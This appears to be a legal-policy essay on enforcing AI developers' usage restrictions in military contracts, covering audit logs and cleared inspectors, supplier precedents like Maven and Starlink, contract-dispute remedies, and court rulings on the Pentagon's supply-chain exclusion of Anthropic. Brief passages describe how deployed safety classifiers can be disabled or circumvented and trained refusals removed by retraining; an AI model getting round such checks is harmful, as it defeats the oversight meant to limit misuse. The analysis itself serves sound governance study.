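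If the developer has no access, it loses its controls in a fairly predictable order. It can no longer see requests or shut off the service from outside. A classifier installed with the model can keep blocking requests, but the developer can't improve it when users find a way around it, and a system administrator might be able to turn it off. Refusals trained into the model last longer, but they too can disappear if the Department has the weights and the right to retrain them. The developer still decides what to put into the next version, the kind of influence the appeals court emphasized in Anthropic's case.

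The contract then has to supply the checks that the developer can't carry out remotely:

- The system keeps a record of requests, blocks, overrides and configuration changes that ordinary users and administrators cannot alter.
- Nobody may disable or replace a classifier without written notice to the developer's cleared representative.
- An inspector who has clearance, and whom both sides accept, examines a random sample of records every quarter and any record with a high risk score.
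- The inspector tells the developer whether the Department complied, without necessarily revealing the operation.

Random sampling finds frequent violations far more easily than rare ones. If 1 percent of requests break the limit, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. If only one request in 10,000 does, the chance is about 3 percent. An inspector looking for a rare but serious violation therefore needs the risk scores, complaints from users or notice of new missions to decide where to look.

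The Department may object that even an inspector adds a security risk. Its auditors and inspectors general already have access to secret programs, so it could choose an inspector from one of their offices. A developer might reasonably doubt that an official inside the Department is independent, but this arrangement would still be much better than having no information.

### Earlier suppliers that tried to limit military use

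Google worked on the Department's Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company. It used machine learning to label objects in drone footage, such as cars, buildings and people. Google said the work was for non-offensive uses, but Trope points out that such labels could help operators identify and select targets for drone strikes. No publicly known contract term would have prevented this.

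Google's managers knew what the company was supplying, but many employees found out from colleagues and then from press reports in early 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it removed in February 2025. Letting the contract expire avoided any argument about breach, but other companies continued the work, and the Department later used Claude in Palantir's version of Maven.

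SpaceX had much more direct control over Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine because it runs the network and can decide where terminals work. Under the service's standard terms, Starlink is not designed or intended for use in weapons. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said in February 2023 that Ukraine had used Starlink in ways that no agreement covered, including to control drones. She said that SpaceX had taken steps to limit such use.

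The best-known episode was in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet in Crimea with naval drones. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request to activate coverage near Crimea, where it had been off. SpaceX thus learned of the intended use because the customer needed its help. Albergotti repeats the report that Musk cut off access in the middle of a Ukrainian operation. That version spread from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, and Isaacson later corrected it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in another part of Ukraine in September 2022, which SpaceX disputed.

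Starlink is the closest example of what the Department fears, a supplier with a veto. The US responded partly by buying more control. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, and Musk said that September that the US government would own and control Starshield, SpaceX's military network. A supplier that operates the service can enforce a limit within minutes, so a military customer has a strong reason to take over the operation or remove the supplier's discretion from the contract.

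Microsoft had both a written limit and control of the servers when it acted against an Israeli military unit in 2025. Its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A review Microsoft published in May had found no evidence that Israel's military had used the company's technology to harm people, though Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

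Microsoft opened a second review after the report. It had promised customers not to look at their content, so it examined its own business records, including those on the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account. On September 25 Microsoft said it had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit, while continuing other work for Israel's defense ministry.

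This is the clearest success of the four, because Microsoft enforced a written prohibition without waiting for a court. It also shows how slow the process can be when the supplier doesn't look at content. Journalists found the use before Microsoft did, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Billing records might help an AI developer in the same way, since they can show a sudden increase in translation or image analysis without anyone reading the prompts. If the model runs on an isolated network, the developer would need the host to send those records.

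The reported terms of Project Nimbus would have prevented a response like Microsoft's. Google and Amazon won this $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government in 2021. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that, according to leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, the companies may not suspend or restrict the government's access even if its use breaks their terms of service. Under these terms, the government may use any of the services as it chooses, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. A company that cut off access could face financial penalties.

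Google has said that Nimbus is not for highly sensitive or classified military work and that its terms of service and usage policy apply. If the leaked description is accurate, those policies could apply and Google would still have no right to suspend service over a violation. The Intercept reported in 2025 that, according to an internal Google assessment from before the contract, the company would have very limited visibility into how Israel used the technology. Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have suspended service under the contract.

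Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. According to the Guardian's sources, its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. A government that expects objections can therefore choose suppliers that agree in advance to give up the power to suspend service.

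## Enforcing the limit after a breach

A developer that believes the Department has broken a usage restriction usually wants the prohibited use to stop, but the usual remedy under federal contract law is money, often paid years later. A FAR contract includes a standard disputes procedure, while an OT agreement has only the procedure the parties wrote into it.

### Making a claim under a FAR contract

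The developer should start by writing to the contracting officer, naming the use and the term it breaks. Under the FAR's *Part 33 Protests, Disputes, and Appeals*, the government tries to settle disagreements at the contracting officer's level. The two sides can bring in a mediator, and one with a security clearance might settle the matter in weeks. Either side can refuse mediation, but an officer who rejects the developer's request for it has to explain why in writing.

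If that fails, the developer files a formal claim. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* (2011) requires the developer to submit the claim in writing within six years. For a claim above $100,000, the developer must also certify that it is acting in good faith and that its figures are accurate. The officer then has 60 days to decide the claim or name a date for a decision. If the officer does neither, the claim counts as denied, so the agency cannot block an appeal by ignoring it.

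Under the overhauled FAR, the six-year period for submitting a claim starts when the developer knew or should have known of the events behind it, which helps the developer if the Department kept a use secret. The developer must have suffered some injury, but it need not have lost money yet. A claim can also seek just an interpretation of the contract, such as whether a ban on "autonomous targeting" covers a drone that picks its own targets inside an area an officer has chosen.

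The contracting officer works for the agency accused of the breach, so the officer will probably deny the claim if senior officials approved the use. Under the U.S. Code, the developer then has 90 days to appeal to a board, normally the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals for the Department, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims instead. A developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor generally needs that contractor to bring the claim.

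A large claim can take years to resolve. *An Uplifting Tale* (McBrady, Nakoneczny and Altman, 2024) describes a Navy contract for four cranes. The supplier finished the first crane in May 2020, and the Navy then found damage during an inspection. In May 2024, the board awarded the supplier about $4.9 million for the Navy's interference.

Claims of $100,000 or less qualify for an accelerated procedure, which the board is supposed to finish within 180 days where possible. A developer that cares more about the ruling than the money could keep its claim within that amount.

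### Whether the developer can stop work

The developer usually has to keep supplying the model during a dispute. The standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, *48.52.233-1 Disputes*, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the end of any dispute "arising under the contract" and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions. If the officer decides that the ban does not cover a targeting program, the developer may have to work under that interpretation until a board or court rejects it.

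In the FAR, a claim "arises under" a contract only if a clause other than the Disputes clause provides the relief the contractor wants. A claim that an office broke a usage restriction normally only "relates to" the contract, because no clause provides a remedy for the developer. The standard Disputes clause therefore doesn't clearly require the developer to keep performing during the dispute. Adding a payment for breach to the usage article could create that duty, so the same article should also let the developer suspend the disputed use.

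Defense officials can close the gap with an alternate version of the clause, which also covers disputes "relating to" the contract. DFARS's *233.215 Contract clauses* (2026) requires this version when the contracting officer determines that continued performance is vital to national security. An officer could easily make that determination for a model that analysts use every day. It is less clear whether the alternate version fits a commercial purchase, because the disputes paragraph in the FAR's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) mentions only disputes "arising under the contract" when it sets out the duty to continue performance.

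The gap may soon disappear for new contracts. A rule proposed on June 23 would extend the standard duty to claims "relating to" the contract, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The government issued a second group of proposals on September 18 and still had a final group to publish, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). For orders under GSA contracts, the duty already covers an alleged breach of the vendor's license.

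A vendor cannot safely rely on its own license to get around these rules. In a 2021 rule published on govinfo, the Environmental Protection Agency said that license terms letting a vendor terminate over an alleged government breach conflicted with the disputes process. In a commercial FAR contract, the disputes paragraph also takes precedence over the license.

### When a government breach excuses the developer

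A material breach by the government can excuse the contractor from continuing work. A breach is material if it is serious enough to defeat much of what the other side bargained for. LexBlog gives the example of a cardinal change, in which the government demands work so different from the original that it amounts to a new contract. A developer could make a similar argument if the Department bought a model for logistics and used it to control weapons.

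Contractors have sometimes won the right to stop work after a government breach. Crowell & Moring's *ASBCA Declares Material Breach, Allows Contractor To Stop Work* (2004) describes a company that provided telephones in Air Force lodgings in Germany. The Air Force ordered the company to let guests use their own calling cards, which deprived it of long-distance charges. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals declared this a material breach and held that the company could stop work and recover lost profits.

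In 2014, Kiewit-Turner won a similar ruling from the civilian contract board over a hospital it was building in Colorado for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA had failed to provide a design that the contractor could build for the agreed price. TELFA calls the ruling unusual and says the board apparently gave weight to the VA's failure to seek more money for the project.

Both contractors asked a board to rule before they relied on the breach to leave the contract. That is the safer order, but an AI developer would have to tolerate the prohibited use while it waited. If it stops work first, a tribunal will judge that decision afterwards. According to Troutman's *Contractors' Duty to Continue Performance May Be Excused*, the Court of Federal Claims has said that stopping must be "warranted under the particular facts", in a case where a roofing contractor said it couldn't finish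 because the government had withheld information it needed.

Stopping work is riskier under the alternate version of the Disputes clause. The Federal Circuit's *Emily Malone D/b/a Precision Cabinet Company, Appellant, v. the United States* (1988) excused a contractor after a material government breach, but the court later added a footnote saying it had not decided whether a breach would excuse a contractor whose contract contained a different Disputes clause. The government will probably cite that footnote against a developer whose contract has the alternate version.

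A mistake also has worse consequences for the contractor than for the government. Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance* warns that tribunals generally treat a refusal to follow the contracting officer's directions during a dispute as abandoning the contract. The government can then terminate for cause and claim its losses. If the government wrongly terminates for cause, the commercial clause only converts the termination into one for convenience.

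Under *Cities Service Helex v. United States* (1976), a contractor that keeps performing after a material breach can lose the right to stop work because of that breach, although it keeps its claim for damages. The developer should therefore state in writing that it is continuing only because the Disputes clause requires it and that it reserves the right to stop. It would also help if the contract defined any use in a named category, such as autonomous targeting, as a material breach. Otherwise, the Department could argue that an office's misuse of the model for one afternoon was trivial compared with two years of permitted work.

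### Why courts seldom stop the use itself

The Tucker Act mainly provides for money. The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions in bid protests, but it generally cannot order specific performance, which would make an agency do what its contract requires. The same limit applies to boards of contract appeals. Under *41 USC 607*, an older version of the law on these boards, a board can grant only the relief that would be available on a contract claim in that court.

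A developer usually cannot avoid this limit by suing in federal district court, though the result depends on the source of its right and the relief it seeks. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company sue to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data because its claim relied on property rights and a trade secrets statute. But a developer's right to keep its model out of targeting normally comes only from the contract.

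A declaration is more realistic. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the board or the Court of Federal Claims can declare what a term means while the contract is still running. Such a ruling does not order anyone to stop, but agencies normally follow it. It can also establish whether the developer may leave the contract without being liable. The board or court may decline to rule if it thinks later damages would be adequate, so the developer should explain why money would not repair the harm.

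### What the breach is worth

Contract damages are meant to put a party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They work badly for usage limits because a breach may cause the developer no financial loss. If an office uses a model for prohibited autonomous targeting for six weeks, the developer still receives its subscription fee. If the developer has lost no money, a court could award it only a token sum, called nominal damages. Courts do not award punitive damages against the government for breach of contract.

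The developer could ask for the difference between the price it charged and the price of a license without the ban. If the restricted license costs $10 million a year and an unrestricted one would cost $12 million, the difference for six weeks of unrestricted use would be about $230,000. As in the copyright cases, this measure treats the breach as an unpaid fee, even though the developer had refused to sell that use. A developer that has never sold an unrestricted license would also struggle to prove what one would cost.

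The developer might try to recover losses from customers who canceled or researchers who resigned when the prohibited use became public. Courts usually reject claims for losses on other business as too remote from the contract. The developer would also have to show that people left because of the breach and not because they disliked its military work in general.

A liquidated sum, which the parties set in advance, would avoid some of these problems. But the sum must be a reasonable forecast of harm that is hard to measure, because a court will not enforce a penalty. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government claimed an agreed sum from an egg supplier that delivered on time but had its inspections done late. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sum because the inspection delay could not have caused the losses it was meant to cover. The Department would make the supplier's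 argument against a $50 million payment for a breach that cost the developer nothing. To support the figure, the drafters could record what the developer expects to spend on investigating misuse, reassuring customers and replacing staff.

The Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, is another obstacle. The standard FAR commercial terms cancel license clauses that would violate the Act by making the government cover a vendor's losses. GSAM's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) also names future fees, penalties and legal costs. Capping the payment for a breach and obligating the money at signing would be safer than an open-ended promise. The Department might still treat the payment as buying permission, so the contract should say that paying it does not allow the use to continue.

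A right to terminate is usually worth more to the developer than a claim for damages, because using it doesn't require proving a loss. OpenAI says on its website that it could end its agreement over a violation, "as with any contract". But the standard FAR commercial clause expressly lets the government terminate for convenience or for cause, and gives the contractor no matching right. As Tillipman points out in Washington Technology, the value of OpenAI's right depends on terms for notice, correction and disputes that OpenAI has not disclosed. For example, if the Department has 60 days to correct a violation, it could end the violation on day 59 and keep the contract.

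### When the government changes the rules

The government may admit that it broke a promise but argue that it did so as a sovereign. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it is not liable as a contractor for "public and general" acts, such as a law that applies to everyone. Under the unmistakability doctrine, a contract does not surrender a sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The Department could invoke both if a new law or order called for a use that the contract prohibits.

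*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limits these defenses. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the institutions could count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill toward their required capital. Congress ended most of that treatment in 1989. The three institutions in the case no longer met the capital rules, and regulators seized two of them.

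The Supreme Court held the government liable. Four justices reasoned that the contracts left Congress free to change the law but required the government to pay for the consequences, so a claim for damages did not need unmistakable terms. Three others thought the unmistakability doctrine applied but found the promise clear enough. The lead opinion also rejected the sovereign acts defense, in part because the 1989 law was largely aimed at the government's own obligations.

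A developer seeking damages can make the same argument. Paying damages for breaching a targeting ban would not prevent the president or Congress from directing military operations. The government would have a weak sovereign acts defense if it relied on Hegseth's order on any-lawful-use terms, because that order concerned the Department's own contracts. A statute requiring every AI company to support military targeting would give it a much stronger defense. If the developer instead asked a court to stop an operation, the government could argue that an injunction would block a sovereign power, the situation in which the unmistakability doctrine is strongest.

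The parties can reduce the uncertainty by stating who bears the risk of a change in the law. For example, the article could require the Department to pay the agreed sum, and allow the developer to leave, even if a later law or policy permits or requires the restricted use. Such a term doesn't limit what Congress can do, and it is similar to the promises the Supreme Court enforced in *Winstar*.

### When the evidence is secret

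Secrecy can end a case before a court decides who broke the contract. The leading example is *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), which concerned the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft. The Navy terminated the contract for default in 1991 and sought the return of about $1.35 billion in payments. The contractors said the Navy had caused their problems by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. The government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

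The Supreme Court held that if courts could not examine the contractors' defense, they could not enforce the government's claim either. It left the parties where they had been on the day they filed suit. The contractors kept the $1.35 billion but could not collect another $1.2 billion they said the government owed them. The two sides settled in 2014, 23 years after the termination.

In a dispute over a usage restriction, the effect of secrecy depends largely on which party needs the court's help. A developer that sues for damages over a secret targeting program may get nothing. If the developer has instead suspended service, the Department may seek compensation for the cost of a replacement. The Department may be unable to collect if secrecy prevents the court from examining the developer's defense that the Department broke the ban. The government would have to weigh the value of its claim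 against that of keeping the information secret.

The Court noted that companies can plan for this risk when they negotiate the timing of payments. An AI developer could ask for its fee at the start of each quarter, so that it isn't owed three months' fees when a dispute begins. The developer could also have a cleared inspector issue an unclassified finding that says only whether the Department complied and on which dates. The government might claim that even this finding is secret, but a court would need to know much less about the operation.

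### One violation under two agreements

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an office starts letting a model select and engage targets without an operator's approval, which its agreement prohibits. The developer learns of this on April 1. The Department says the weapon has passed its internal review. As in the earlier example, an unrestricted license would cost $2 million more a year.

In one version, the developer has a commercial FAR contract with the ban in the attached license, and the contracting officer has included the broader duty to continue. In the other, it has an OT agreement that gives the Department seven days to answer a complaint. The developer may then suspend only the disputed use, and a cleared expert has 45 days to decide who is right. Operations already under way may continue for three more days after the notice. The agreement also entitles the developer to damages for a breach.

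| Step | Commercial FAR contract | OT agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | April 1, 2027: the developer writes to the contracting officer | April 1, 2027: the developer notifies the agreements officer and the expert |
| First answer | No fixed deadline | April 8: the Department's answer is due |
| Use during the dispute | Continues | Stops on April 9 |
| Decision | The developer files a certified claim on May 3, and the officer denies it on July 2 | The expert finds a breach on May 24 |
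| Further review | Appeal to the board by September 30, 2027, or a lawsuit by July 2, 2028 | A lawsuit for money in the Court of Federal Claims |
| Likely relief | Mid-2029, if the board takes about two years | April 9, 2027, with any disputed damages coming later |
| Result | About 28 months of prohibited use, then a declaration and at most about $4.7 million | 39 days of prohibited use and about $214,000, if the court accepts the price difference |

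Under the FAR contract, the developer could use the accelerated procedure if it claimed no more than $100,000. If it appealed in early July 2027, it might have a ruling by early January 2028, about ten months after the use began. That is much sooner than mid-2029, but the Department could have finished a short military campaign in those ten months.

Most of the difference comes from the suspension article, because without it a disputes process like Raytheon's could let the targeting continue for months. The OT result also depends on someone turning the function off. On an isolated network, the Department's administrators would have to do that, and if they refused, the developer could again only sue for money.

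If the Department considers the weapon important, it would probably respond to the suspension by ending the agreement and hiring a competitor. The developer's model would then no longer be choosing targets, but the competitor's model might be choosing them instead.

### Whether a late remedy is worth having

Tillipman doubts that such remedies can govern military AI. By the time a developer terminates, the Department has already used the model in the prohibited way. Termination also ends the uses nobody objects to. An analyst summarizing maintenance reports would lose access because another office had misused the model for targeting. A declaration two years later does not repair the harm if the prohibited use killed someone.

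She also partly answers that criticism by pointing out that a contract term gives the developer a breach claim it would otherwise lack. The developer can then ask a court for a declaration and force the government either to produce evidence or to invoke secrecy. The Department's lawyers would know this when an office asked them to approve a new use. Officials might not want to sign a memo approving a breach of contract, even if they would never worry about a $200,000 judgment.

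A right to leave can also give a contractor influence before it exercises that right. After the board ruled for Kiewit-Turner, the contractor began to leave the hospital site, and the VA soon negotiated an interim agreement to continue construction. The VA needed that contractor because the hospital was half-built. An AI developer has similar influence only while its model is hard to replace, and much less if a competitor's model is already installed on the same network.

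Damages alone do little to protect a usage restriction because they are small, slow to recover and hardest to win for secret uses. A breach claim is more useful against a program that will run for years, since even a late declaration can affect the rest of the program. For a single strike or a short surveillance operation, the developer needs a right to suspend the use and the technical ability to do so.

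## What the government can do to a developer that refuses

Refusing to drop a usage restriction can cost a developer much more than its contract with the Department. The Department obligated only about $2 million when it awarded Anthropic's agreement in July 2025. After the two sides split in 2026, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its revenue for the year by several billion dollars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic assumed that federal agencies and defense contractors would have to stop using Claude.

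### The options in order of severity

The government's mildest response to a refusal is to buy from someone else. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. Competition rules and the First Amendment limit that freedom. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing a contract because they spoke out on a public matter, though courts weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer. Neither limit stops the Department from rejecting a company that won't sign a term the Department wants.

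The Department can also end an OT agreement under its termination article or terminate a FAR contract for convenience. The developer loses future orders but can still sell to other agencies and to companies that work for the military.

Two statutes let the Department exclude a supplier from other companies' contracts as well as its own. According to Lawfare, the government had publicly used these powers only once before 2026, in September 2025.

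Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that foreign suppliers could plant defects in military systems. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. To exclude a supplier, the secretary must find a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must also consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

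The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Any agency head can use it, and it covers information technology more generally. The risk can come from "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The agency must normally notify the company and let it respond before excluding it, but can delay this for an urgent national security reason. The company can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and must file within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

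The government's most severe option is to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its product, because the company then cannot withdraw.

| Option | What the government has to show | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buy elsewhere | Compliance with competition rules and no unlawful motive | The sale |
| End the agreement | The grounds in the termination clause, often just the government's interest | Future orders |
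| Exclude under section 3252 | A risk that an adversary will subvert a national security system, and no reasonable lesser measure | Work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor |
| Exclude under section 4713 | A risk that any person will manipulate a covered product, and no reasonable lesser measure | Work for the excluding agency, including through its contractors |
| Compel supply | A national defense need for the order | The right to refuse the order, and possibly its own terms |

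### Whether the Defense Production Act could remove the usage terms

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders that the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, and to fill them before other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully disobeying is a crime. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a company facing such an order should first check that they are still in force.

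The Act does not specify whether a seller keeps its license terms. A developer's best argument comes from Commerce Department regulations on priority orders, which generally allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic has never supplied a model without a usage policy, so it could argue that the policy is one of its established terms.

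The government could reply that the regulations let Commerce direct otherwise. It could also use the allocation power, which the president may exercise "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. A court might accept that those words let the government rewrite a software license, but Congress wrote them with scarce goods such as steel in mind, and no court appears to have decided the question.

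Whether the Act authorizes an order probably depends on what the government demands. An order to keep supplying Claude Gov on its existing terms fits the Act well. It is uncertain whether the Act covers an order to supply the same model without the usage policy. An order to train a new version that never refuses a military request would be the hardest to defend, because the company does not sell that product. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will say.

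Using the Act to compel Anthropic would add little to what the Department could already do with the copy of the model on its systems. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits there, so the Department could have ignored them and defended against a claim for modest damages. The Act would matter much more for the next version, which only Anthropic could train.

Hegseth threatened to use the Act on February 24 but chose exclusion three days later.

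### What happened after February 26

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's 5:00 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate during that period.

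A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban meant a company selling boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Civilian agencies began to comply that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

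The Department prepared its formal justification afterwards. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determinations, which relied on both exclusion statutes, on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days and to put the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense companies.

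It is less clear when the Department ended the $200 million agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March 4 notice. But the government later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and the judge said this was because she had temporarily blocked the government's actions.

The measures also affected customers who had no part in the dispute. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic about the consequences for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

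On March 9 Anthropic sued in a California court and in the D.C. Circuit, where any challenge under section 4713 has to go. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction against the two public directives and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Department to keep using Claude.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Department obtains AI during a war, the Clearinghouse reports. They also described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That description mattered later, when they had to decide whether the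 Department had punished Anthropic for its speech.

Other parts of the government were still working with the company. Amodei met senior White House officials in April to discuss Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying it.

### The August 27 ruling in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She accepted that the Department may choose its AI vendors, but held that it had gone far beyond that.

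For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found direct evidence of that motive in the government's words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo said the risk had increased as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

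The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin rejected that argument mainly because the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without causing a security concern and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. The government had also said in a filing that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation even by accepting the Department's terms.

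The second reason is weaker than the first, because the Department could distrust a company for refusing a term and still worry about it after it gave in. The two years of use under the same restrictions are better evidence that the refusal alone did not cause the response.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by labeling it a national security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first hearing from it. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the government had put a Chinese company on a public list of military companies without adequate notice. A hearing could have made a difference for Anthropic because Michael's memo was largely about the company disabling or altering Claude during an operation, which Anthropic cannot do once the Department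 has installed the model.

On section 3252, Lin held that the statute concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. She found procedural failures as well:

- The secretary had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any.
- The Department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

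She also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. On March 17, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. The government also stopped defending Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and conceded that no statute authorized it.

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and approved a permanent injunction, but left the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies avoided liability because they had taken only interim steps or none.

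### The September 25 ruling in Washington

A week after Lin's decision, the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court agreed and upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes the main passages.

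Section 4713 applies when someone might "manipulate" the way a product is built or works and thereby "deny" one of its functions. Katsas held that this does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions.

Anthropic argued that it could not shut off or change an installed model. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He had raised the same point at the May argument. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said it hardly mattered whether the risk came from the current model or its replacement, because AI would be "totally different" in three months.

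This answers Anthropic's technical argument only in part. The Department tests every new version and decides when to install it, so it could keep the old version if it disliked how the new one behaved. It would then fall behind, a drawback for a military that wants new models within 30 days of release. But a supplier that offers an unsuitable upgrade has not necessarily taken anything away from the customer.

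The majority also gave Hegseth wide discretion over lesser measures. He could make a "clean break" with Anthropic and did not have to study every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) had argued that the Department skipped steps that section 4713 requires. The majority held that any error in the notice was harmless. The Department had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his decision. The majority also rejected the due process claim, holding that the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards.

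The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the company's exclusion resulted from its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not from that advocacy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the argument, she had called the Department's action "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she took "manipulate" to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general word in light of the words around it. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat".

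The majority has the better argument about who can pose a risk, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the older law. But Henderson is more convincing about which conduct counts, because if "manipulate" covers any design choice that withholds a function, a company that removes a feature from its word processor could qualify as a supply-chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words describe different threats.

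### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because that statute defines the risk more narrowly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct beyond sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
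| Hearing the company first | Not in the statute, but Lin held that the Constitution required it for Anthropic | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Both courts considered the same refusal, memo and week of events, but Lin found that public criticism was a substantial motive and the D.C. Circuit found that it was not the cause. The different definitions do not explain this disagreement. The orders do not conflict, because they cover different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which the two men announced in openly hostile posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

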